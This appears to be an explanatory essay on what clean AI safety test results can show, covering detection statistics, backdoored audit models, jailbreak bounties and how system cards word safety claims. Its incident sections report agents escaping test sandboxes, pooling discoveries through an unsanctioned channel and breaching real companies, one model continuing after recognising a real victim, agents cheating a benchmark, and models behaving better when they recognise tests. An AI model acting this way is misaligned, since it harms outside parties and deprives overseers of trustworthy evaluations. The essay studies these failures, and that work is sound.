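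The method is much more realistic than a benchmark, but it can't measure behaviour that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Past conversations may also be a poor guide to what people will ask a more capable model. OpenAI presents the method as a complement to red-teaming.

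Attackers cause a deeper problem because they search for failures, whereas a benchmark samples prompts. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who sends 100,000 random prompts will almost certainly find nothing. An attacker who studies each refusal and adjusts the next prompt may find the weakness in an afternoon, and can then use it every time and share it with others. For that attacker, the failure rate has risen from one in ten million to nearly 100%, although the model hasn't changed. This is why Kaur insists that a failure rate describes a model and a testing method together.

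Red teams imitate this kind of search, but one adaptive campaign is one trial. If an expert sends a hundred messages and bases each on the last reply, they aren't a hundred independent attempts. To get a second trial, someone else has to start again without knowing what the expert learned. For a single failed campaign, the exact form of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 95% on the success rate of similar campaigns. Five independent failures lower the bound only to 45%. A report that an expert team "made thousands of attempts" without success may describe one trial, and is persuasive only to the extent that readers already know the team usually succeeds against weak systems.

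### Measuring detection power with a positive control

Testers can measure how often they succeed by running the same test on a system they know has the failure. Laboratories do this routinely and call such a system a positive control. If the testers break the control in nine of ten independent campaigns, their detection power is probably high and a clean result on the new system deserves some weight, but it deserves very little if they break the control in only two. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report the detection rate.

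A few successes with a control prove less than they seem to. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, testers who catch the failure in ten out of ten independent runs can be 95% confident only that their detection power is above 74%.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built positive controls on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model, then listed ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, and the researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and set of tools.

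With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which had another AI model write many varied openings for the hidden-behaviour model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Some tools lowered the success rate, including one that altered the hidden-behaviour model's internal workings to make it more honest, which reduced the rate to 22.3%.

If an auditor catches 58% of problem models and never raises a false alarm, a clean audit has a likelihood ratio of 0.42. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of a problem before the audit should still think there is about a 30% chance after it. In practice the remaining suspicion would be higher. Sheshadri and colleagues told the investigator that there was a behaviour to find and always asked for ten guesses, so the benchmark doesn't show how often the investigator would raise a false alarm. An auditor without the answers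 would also have to work out which of the ten guesses was right.

Repeating the audit helps less with some failures than an average detection rate suggests, because some behaviours were much harder to find than others. If every run had an independent 58% chance of finding a behaviour, three runs would miss it only about 7% of the time. But using ordinary chat, the investigator found that a model had an unusual concern with animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and found excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64.

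Measured detection power also depends heavily on the design of the control. The best tool succeeded in up to 87% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It gave only modest gains on models that had learned from example conversations, and those gains largely disappeared when the researchers used a stronger method to train the models not to confess. A developer who tests with easy controls will greatly overestimate its detection power, and nobody knows which kind of control is most like a failure that arises by accident. A positive control also exaggerates detection power if the real system recognises tests and behaves better during them.

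### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A test that records only passes and failures loses information. It records two refusals the same way, even if one prompt had no chance of producing a harmful answer and the other had one chance in a thousand.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each prompt's "elicitation probability", the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted output. Developers can sometimes calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to words, but otherwise they have to sample many answers. A few prompts usually have much higher elicitation probabilities than the rest, and most of the risk comes from them.

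Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that the highest probabilities grow in a regular pattern as the number of prompts increases. If the probability is written as 10 to the power of minus some number, that number should shrink by the same proportion each time the sample grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of success, which is 10 to the power −6, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 10 to the power −4. The number has shrunk by a third, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should have a chance of about 0.2% and the worst in 100,000 a chance of about 1.7%. A test on 1,000 prompts that finds no failures could therefore still provide evidence that failures will occur at a larger scale. The published method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the sample, using a logarithmic scale on which this pattern is straight.

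To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small samples to forecast the risk from the rest. When they forecast the risk for 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates matter most for safety because they give developers false confidence.

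A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is much narrower than the uncertainty after an ordinary test that finds nothing. It is unclear whether the pattern holds for billions of requests, because the largest deployments in these experiments were only about a thousand times larger than the samples. The ten highest scores can also vary a lot between samples. Above all, the forecasts assume that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. They address the larger number of requests in deployment, but not attackers who adapt their prompts to find failures.

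*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method for estimating how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a single prompt. The method samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then adjusts for how much less likely the real model is to give them. It can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the real model would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time. But any such estimate applies only to a defined set of prompts, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) identifies the need to define that set explicitly as one of the main difficulties.

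### Measuring how much effort a break takes

When attackers search for ways past a safeguard, measuring how long a break takes is often more useful than asking whether one is possible, because almost any safeguard will fail eventually but most criminals will give up at some point. The 40-fold rise in the effort UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak is one such measurement.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn such measurements into an estimate of risk. Experts first write a set of requests that someone planning an attack would need to make. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers past the safeguards, and the developer records how long each person takes to get each answer. The developer adds time for obstacles tested separately, such as having to open a new account after a ban. The result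 is a curve showing how much time an attacker must spend on evasion to get a given number of answers.

The developer then compares that time with how long real attackers keep trying. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the damage from each success (D), the distribution f(t) of how long people keep trying, and the chance p(t) of success after time t. The expected yearly damage is a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where the integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates this for attackers with no assistant and for attackers with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the damage that the assistant adds.

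To get p(t) for the guarded assistant, Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards only slow attackers down. Someone who makes Q useful requests a week needs r/Q weeks to make r requests of an unguarded assistant. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) weeks, where E(r) is the evasion time the red team measured.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt a certain attack, that each success does $10 million of damage, and that the developer will accept at most $5 million of added damage a year. The red team finds that attackers must spend a week getting past the assistant's safeguards for every week of useful work they get from it, so 12 weeks of effort gets them as far as 6 weeks with an unguarded assistant. Suppose also that the chance of success with an unguarded assistant is zero after 2 weeks, 1% after 4 weeks, 2% after 6, 5% after 12 and 12% after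 24.

| Time before giving up | Attempts a year | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 70 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 25 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 24 weeks | 5 | 3% | 12% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.40 | 2.55 | 0.75 |

The unguarded assistant adds 2.15 successes a year, or $21.5 million of damage. The guarded one adds 0.35, or $3.5 million, which is within the limit. In this example, the result supports release even though the red team broke the safeguards.

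A short test that found nothing could support it less well. Suppose instead that the red team worked for one week and got no useful answers. The developer then knows only that a break takes this team more than a week. It can't rule out that an attacker would find a universal jailbreak on the eighth day and have unrestricted use of the model from then on. If the safeguards delay an attacker by only a week, and the chance of success rises evenly between the figures above, the assistant adds about $16.5 million of damage a year, more than three times the limit. The developer could assume that a break takes much longer, but the test wouldn't justify that assumption.

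The answer also depends on the red team's skill. If real attackers need only half as much time as the red team to get past the safeguards, the added damage rises from $3.5 million to about $9.5 million. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teamers who are more competent than the novices they stand in for, have at least the same resources, and receive large payments for success. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in.

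The effort needed to bypass safeguards can also fall suddenly after release, when someone publishes a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working for as long as the model is available, and to look for jailbreaks on the internet and black markets as a criminal would. Developers would then have a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation with example figures, risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes only a few days, which the researchers leave as an open problem.

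Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that several of their model's assumptions are false. For example, it assumes that time is the only way the assistant affects an attacker's chances, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. They call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model is generally better than none. Google DeepMind's paper likewise says that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that more research is needed to relate this difficulty to overall risk. The weakest inputs to Clymer and colleagues' model are the number of attempts and the patience of attackers, and red-teaming cannot supply either.

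## What has happened to systems that passed their tests?

Some systems with clean test results have since faced more attackers or harsher conditions, with publicly known outcomes. The useful cases are those where a developer published a claim after testing and later events gave some evidence for or against it. The clearest come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish enough about their tests for outsiders to compare the claims with what happened later.

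### A bug bounty and a public demonstration

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs and stop the exchange if it looks harmful. Developers list permitted and forbidden kinds of content, have AI generate examples of each, and train the filters on them. The main aim is to block universal jailbreaks that would make a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

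Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults. Of the 405 people invited, 183 took an active part. Over two months they spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400) trying to make the model answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Some extracted harmful information, but nobody got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, reported that "no universal jailbreak was discovered".

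Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. This time 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh, four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and another came close.

The two systems differed. The bounty prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical. Anthropic had since built a version that refused far fewer and needed less computing power, with filters trained to block information on chemical weapons. The demonstration's questions were all about chemical weapons, and it seems to have used filters of this later kind. Participants in the demonstration also had an automated grader that showed whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker wouldn't have.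 Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the filters.

Even without these differences, the two results would be compatible. By the rule of three, a clean result from 183 people means that up to 1.6% of such people could still succeed. In the demonstration, one in 339 did, or about 0.3%. At that rate, there would have been a 58% chance that all the bounty hunters failed. Measured in hours, at one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a bounty of 4,720 hours would find none about 28% of the time. The bounty was therefore too small to distinguish a system that nobody could break from one that a few hundred people would break within a week. Before the demonstration ended, Anthropic had warned that its classifiers might not prevent every universal jailbreak.

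### Later versions of the classifiers

Anthropic has kept redesigning the filters and paying people to attack them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on four systems. They count a high-risk vulnerability when one attack gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and a universal jailbreak when it gets such answers to all eight.

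| System | Attempts by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version of that filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system in 569,000 attempts. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's clean result was therefore a poor guide to what attackers with such skills and tools could do.

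Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in the production system in about 1,736 hours of work. The filters probably did get better, but the table does not establish steady improvement. On the previous design, people who found universal jailbreaks took 27 hours on average, while the only one against the second system took 100. But red-teamers also made far fewer attempts on the production system. If it were as weak as the previous design, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and there would have been a 32% chance of finding none. The same people make many of the attempts, so a run of failures is even more likely than this calculation suggests. The questions and the payments also changed between rounds.

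### OpenAI's claims and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI gave a small group of partners access to its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026 and published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on the 26th. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, contains three claims that events soon tested. The first is that the two larger models, Sol and Terra, "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The second is that, in simulations of coding work inside OpenAI, Sol exceeded what users had asked for more often than its predecessor, but "absolute rates remain low", and OpenAI had never seen it take an action that formed part of a broader misaligned plan. The third is that staff found no new kinds of misaligned behaviour when they searched simulated ChatGPT conversations.

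OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working separately, in sealed environments, on a set of hacking challenges called ExploitGym, but by 9 July they were on the open internet without permission. Between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July.

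The claim about ability was not clearly wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to an unreleased research model of about Sol's size. Agents running on Sol reproduced one step of the attack and copied some private test data to a public page, which isn't a complete attack on a hardened target. But a reader of the card could easily have concluded that models of this generation could not yet do such damage. Around 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned shared channel that week, and a test of a single agent would not measure what so many can do by pooling their discoveries.

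The claims about conduct didn't cover the setting where things went wrong. OpenAI had estimated how often Sol overreached in ordinary coding work and chat, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing hacking challenges with reduced safeguards and very high reasoning effort. OpenAI had measured a milder form of the same fault, though. The card describes Sol using credentials that its user hadn't authorised, and suggests that the model's persistence at the highest levels of effort was part of the cause. After the break-in, OpenAI again named persistence as one of the causes. The earlier test had found the problem, but OpenAI was wrongly reassured by the low rate.

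A failure that is rare in any single run can become likely over many runs. If one run in a thousand would start looking for a way out of its environment, the chance that at least one of 1,200 independent runs does so is about 70%. The agents also weren't independent. Once one had found a way out, it passed the information to the others, so a single rare failure could become hundreds.

OpenAI wrote afterwards that it "had tested and validated" the environment, and that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Nobody outside the company can judge that test, because OpenAI mentioned it only after the environment had failed. The result had also been out of date for weeks, since an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. In early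 July OpenAI rebuilt the service that the agents had misused and resumed its tests, but the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, staff improved the software during the investigation using what they knew of the incident. If the current version includes those improvements, a different kind of failure would be a fairer test of it.

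### Failures of the model and failures of the test

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The exercises asked the models to break into fictional companies and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

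Anthropic's instructions for each exercise told its models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the environments, had left the machines connected, and neither company knew it.

The models did not cause that failure of the test environment, but how they behaved outside it is a separate matter. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on whether its actions might have real effects, but returned to the view that everything was simulated. Software it released ran on 15 real systems. A third, internal model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

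Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". This seems fair for Mythos 5, although Anthropic thinks the model should not have gone to such lengths whatever it had concluded about its surroundings. It is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, because a model that recognises a real victim and continues has a fault of its own, even if it would never have encountered the victim without the misconfiguration. Anthropic is also judging its own models, and said at the time that it was arranging a review by METR.

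Anthropic's earlier exercises measured whether a model could break in and gave no credit for noticing that it should stop. If the environment had been sealed as intended, Opus 4.7 would have finished its runs without harming anyone, and nobody would have learned that it doesn't stop. Developers could test for this fault deliberately by building a sealed exercise in which some of the targets appear to be real outsiders and counting how often the model backs off. The test would work only if the model took the pretend outsiders for real ones.

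OpenAI's incident involved both kinds of failure to a greater degree. The environment had unknown flaws, the monitoring was off, and staff missed warnings. But the agents also got round restrictions they had recognised as such, and OpenAI found that some training had rewarded similar conduct. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, paused, and went ahead when another agent told it to. Others refused to take part. Sealing the environment would fix the first set of problems but not the model's tendency to get round restrictions.

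The failures of the environment also made the scores unreliable. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary of the same title that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. A high score obtained this way shows that the model can cheat, but not how good it is at the task the test was meant to measure.

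### Evaluation awareness

The Claude models wrongly concluded that they were in a simulation, but the more common worry is that models will correctly recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves otherwise, even if it has no plan to deceive. Training rewards good behaviour in situations that resemble tests, so the model may have learned to be careful in them.

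Running a larger test reduces the error due to chance, but not the error due to the model recognising tests. If a model misbehaves on 1% of requests in real use, but recognises nine out of ten tests and never misbehaves on those, testers will see it fail on about 0.1% of their prompts. A test of a few hundred prompts will probably find no failures. A test of a million will find about a thousand, which is enough to estimate the rate very precisely, but the estimate will be ten times too low. If the model recognises every test, it will pass all million.

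Developers can make models less likely to recognise tests by making the tests resemble real use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed the beginnings of real coding sessions and had software imitate the files and tools that the model would have used. It then had another copy of Sol act as a judge, showing it pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. The judge picked the simulated session 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the simulation was convincing but not perfect. Seeing two sessions side by side gave the judge an advantage over a model under test, which sees only one. But even a few recognisable sessions can hide a rare failure if the model is likely to misbehave in those sessions.

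Developers can also read a model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions being tested. The agents at OpenAI mentioned it openly. They had read about how ExploitGym was scored and spent days trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. OpenAI calls such reasoning about scoring metagaming. But a count of these remarks is only a minimum. The GPT-5.6 system card describes tests in which a user's suggestion influenced Sol's conclusions, though Sol's reasoning never acknowledged the influence. Signs that a model is in a test could influence it in the same way.

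After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This is good for ChatGPT users, but it also means that a clean result in one setting can be almost no guide to behaviour in another. If a model misbehaved in 1% of bare runs and 0.01% of runs under ChatGPT's conditions, 520 trials under the latter would probably all be clean, yet they wouldn't show how the model behaves in OpenAI's own laboratory. The test doesn't show whether the rate fell because the model recognised a test, obeyed better instructions or both.

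A model that believes it is being tested may also take actions it would otherwise avoid, because it assumes that the test has been made safe. Mythos 5 seems to have done this, since its written reasoning noted that its actions would be unacceptable on the real internet. A model that wrongly assumes it is in a test may be more dangerous in real use than one that can't tell. Developers can make some tests easier to run by telling models more often that they are in simulations, but this may teach models to treat real systems as simulated.

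### Tests that changed what a company did

Red-teaming has also worked as its supporters hope. Attacks on the earlier Constitutional Classifiers revealed two general weaknesses, and Cunningham and colleagues redesigned the filters to address them. The new system refuses 0.05% of ordinary requests, compared with 0.38% for the version reported in 2025. In the original bounty, one report looked at first like a universal jailbreak. The cause was an error in how Anthropic had set up the system, which let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Testing the filter on its own would not have found that error.

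Tests have also stopped a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The July agents had shown the same fault, and OpenAI had been working on it since. Shelving the launch is what the Seoul commitments ask for when a risk can't be reduced, and it is the strongest case in the public record of a bad test result changing a company's decision.

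Anthropic staff stopped all cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day the company's review began, once they found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day they had identified all three incidents.

Some clean results have also lasted, though it is hard to know how much credit the tests deserve. Neither Anthropic nor Sharma and colleagues report a universal jailbreak of the original bounty prototype. But the prototype was impractical to deploy, so attackers haven't had months to work on it. For the production system, the January 2026 paper covers red-teaming and a month-long trial on real traffic. The trial measured how many requests the filters blocked but could not show how many attacks they missed.

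Forecasts of everyday failures have done better. OpenAI checks its method by simulating GPT-5.5's conversations and comparing them with what GPT-5.5 did in use. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests how faithful the simulation is, and a true forecast would be harder. OpenAI could not check the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 system card against later events because it had since changed the method.

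### Why these cases give no failure rate

The public record can't show what share of systems with clean test results later failed, because the number of known failures depends on who looked for them and who disclosed them. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until late July, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to search. Anthropic had reached two affected organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed anything. If OpenAI hadn't made its announcement, Anthropic might still appear to have a clean record.

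According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents beyond the famous ones, across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log incidents systematically and open the worst to independent investigation. Axios notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Such an incident helps show how reliable clean test results are only if the developer had already published a result for that behaviour. Companies that publish little have few claims to contradict, so a collection of contradicted claims will make the more open companies look worse.

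The denominator for a failure rate is also missing. When a model passes its tests and causes no trouble, nobody announces it and journalists have no reason to write about it. When a test leads to a fix, nobody can count the failure it prevented. GPT-6.1 Astra might have caused a disaster in October or might have been harmless. Anthropic's 141,006 runs are a rare example of a known denominator, with six incidents, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six happened in the same exercise, and the figure describes one company's hacking tests, so it can't be applied to models in public use.

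Unreported incidents make clean results look more reliable than they are, and unreported successes make them look less reliable. Nobody knows which effect is larger. An incident log like the one METR proposes would improve the count of failures. Calculating a failure rate would also require companies to register each clean result when they obtain it, with the behaviour tested and the conditions, and to report later on the systems for which nothing went wrong.

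## How are safety claims based on testing worded?

A company registering a clean result would have to state exactly what the result showed, and the usual wordings leave much unspecified. Safety statements in system cards mostly take one of five forms: the amount of testing effort and its result, "no evidence of" a danger, "below the threshold", "cannot rule out", or a graded verdict such as "low risk". Each commits the company to less than many readers will assume. Anthropic's cards from September 2026 contain most of these forms, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the outside evaluators use them too.

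### Effort and result

The most informative statements report what testers did and what happened. For example, Anthropic estimated in a post about its 2025 bug bounty that 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours on the programme (the research paper's estimate was 4,720 hours) and reported that "no universal jailbreak was discovered". Literally, this means that those people did not succeed in that time under those rules, and good records are enough to support that claim. Readers will probably infer that universal jailbreaks of the system are very hard to find. That inference also needs evidence that people like these usually break weak systems in that time.

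Companies can use the same form when a test finds some failures. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). Most scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1.

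The headline uses these figures to make a claim about the model in general, but they support it only if the model behaves the same way in real use. Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, more often than any other recent Claude model, voiced suspicion that they were in a test, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The fall from 39% to 3.1% could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

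The UK AI Security Institute also reports results in this form. For example, it gave the share of simulated runs in which Astra attacked targets outside its task. The institute warns that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety, so such a figure should not be taken as a measure of the whole system's safety.

### "No evidence of"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says of the model's protections against hacking misuse: "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." This would be true whether experts had attacked the protections for a year or nobody had looked. Readers are likely to assume a serious search and may conclude that no such jailbreak exists. They may also miss the qualifier "critical-severity", which means the statement would be true even if testers had found many less serious jailbreaks.

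To justify the stronger reading, Anthropic would need to report how hard people searched, what counts as critical, and how often the same people find a critical jailbreak in filters known to have one. The company chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks for Opus 5.5, even though this meant blocking more harmless requests, so it evidently did not think its search had settled the question.

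The card also states that Anthropic sees "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". A statement like this is reassuring only if some of the tests could have shown signs of such capabilities. For instance, Anthropic's test of whether Mythos 5.2 could rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities could hardly reveal an ability to invent a new kind of attack.

### "Below the threshold"

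Anthropic distinguishes two levels of ability with chemical and biological weapons. A model at level CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold".

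The literal claim is that the model falls below a threshold the company set itself. A reader who sees only this claim may infer that the model gives little help to someone who wants a weapon, but the same sentence of the card places the model at CB-1. Tests of the relevant ability could justify the literal claim if they allow for under-elicitation. The broader inference would require an estimate of the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

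Anthropic supports its conclusion in the Opus 5.5 card by reporting that the model did not improve on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. This is better than a low score alone, because experts can ask whether those weaknesses matter and whether more skilled testers could get round them. But the card doesn't specify what result would have put the model over the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asks what number would have triggered CB-2 in Anthropic's next card. Unless the company sets that number in advance, outsiders can't tell whether a model fell below the threshold or the company changed it.

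Qualifiers can also make a threshold hard to reach. Anthropic writes that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of its AI development. This statement would still be true if the pace had increased 1.8-fold, if it had doubled for only a month, or if it had doubled but the company could not trace the change to AI. The qualifiers may be sensible, but the statement does not mean that there was no acceleration.

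Google DeepMind's alert thresholds make this form more useful, because a model below the alert should still be some distance from the danger.

### "Cannot rule out"

When a company says it cannot rule out a danger, it means its evidence leaves the question open. Anthropic said this about Claude Opus 4 and weapons, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Such a statement does not show that the company believes the danger is real, or that its lawyers are being careful. An ambiguous result from a good test leaves the question open, and so does any result from a bad test. Readers could infer that the company believes the danger is real only if it also had positive signs of the ability, such as scores close to the threshold.

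The same evidence can sometimes support either "below the threshold" or "cannot rule out". After placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, Anthropic adds: "We hold this judgment with some uncertainty." Strictly, a company that is uncertain whether a model has an ability has not ruled it out. If Anthropic had written that it could not rule out CB-2, a precautionary rule like the one it followed for Opus 4 would have called for stronger safeguards. Instead, it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Its judgement about CB-2 may well have been right, but because the wording can determine which safeguards apply, a company should state in its card how much doubt it would accept before switching from "below the threshold" to "cannot rule out".

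### Graded verdicts

In the same card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". This places the risk on the company's own scale, but readers have to supply their own numbers, which could differ enormously. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, a one-in-a-hundred chance means 10,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means one. To justify any particular reading, the company would have to define its grades, the period they cover and the harms they include, and show how the evidence leads to the grade.

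Graded verdicts have the advantage that they can change. Anthropic says it moved from "very low" because it became less certain after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The grade therefore combines how likely the company thinks a disaster is with how unsure it is, and a reader can't separate the two.

The grade then stayed at "low" for Opus 5.5. Help Net Security also reports "low" for the 5.2 models, even though sandbox escapes had fallen from 21% to 3.1% since Mythos 5.1. Perhaps the scale is too coarse to show the improvement, or perhaps the models' suspicion that they were being tested offset it. The two ratings may also cover different risks, because the Opus 5.5 card refers to catastrophic harm and the news report to unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations.

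In July, OpenAI said that the rates at which GPT-5.6 Sol overreached "remain low". That statement describes the frequency per run, not the overall risk.

Outsiders can dispute a safety verdict but can rarely refute it. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's conclusions about the autonomy of its 5.2 models, partly on the basis of a METR report, in a section titled "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". If Anthropic had stated a criterion for its conclusions, both sides could have checked the evidence against it.

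### Claims that borrow other evidence

System cards also use the phrase "consistent with" to describe test results. Anthropic writes that external testing by METR "produced findings consistent with this assessment" of Mythos 5.1's ability to automate AI research. Findings are consistent with an assessment if they do not contradict it, so even a short test that almost any model would pass can meet that standard. Readers are more likely to infer that METR agrees with Anthropic. Quoting METR's own conclusion would show whether it does.

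The other phrase is "comparable to". Anthropic describes the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 as comparably robust to those on Fable 5.1. It also says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1 while blocking about 55% fewer requests. Both claims about Fable 5.2 can be true if most of the requests it no longer blocks were harmless.

But a comparison that finds no difference is also a clean result, and its value depends on whether the test could have detected a difference. Small undetected losses can add up over several releases. If each new set of filters could be 20% easier to break than the last without the comparison revealing it, then after four releases the filters could be about twice as easy to break as the originals, even though the claim made for each release seemed reasonable. Comparing each release with the same well-tested early version would prevent this.

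### How auditors word a search that found nothing

Accountants have a formal way to express how thorough a search was. The International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (ISAE 3000) allows two levels of assurance for independent checks on matters other than past financial accounts, such as a company's sustainability report.

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. They then give a positive conclusion that, in their opinion, the report follows the stated rules in all material respects. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk. They then give a negative conclusion that nothing has come to their attention that causes them to believe the report is materially wrong. Full audits and more limited reviews of financial accounts follow separate standards with a similar pair of wordings.

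"Nothing has come to our attention" resembles "we have not found evidence", but ISAE 3000 imposes duties on practitioners who use it. They must do enough work for the result to be meaningful, and investigate further if they find anything suspicious before reaching a conclusion. They must also summarise the work and tell readers that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

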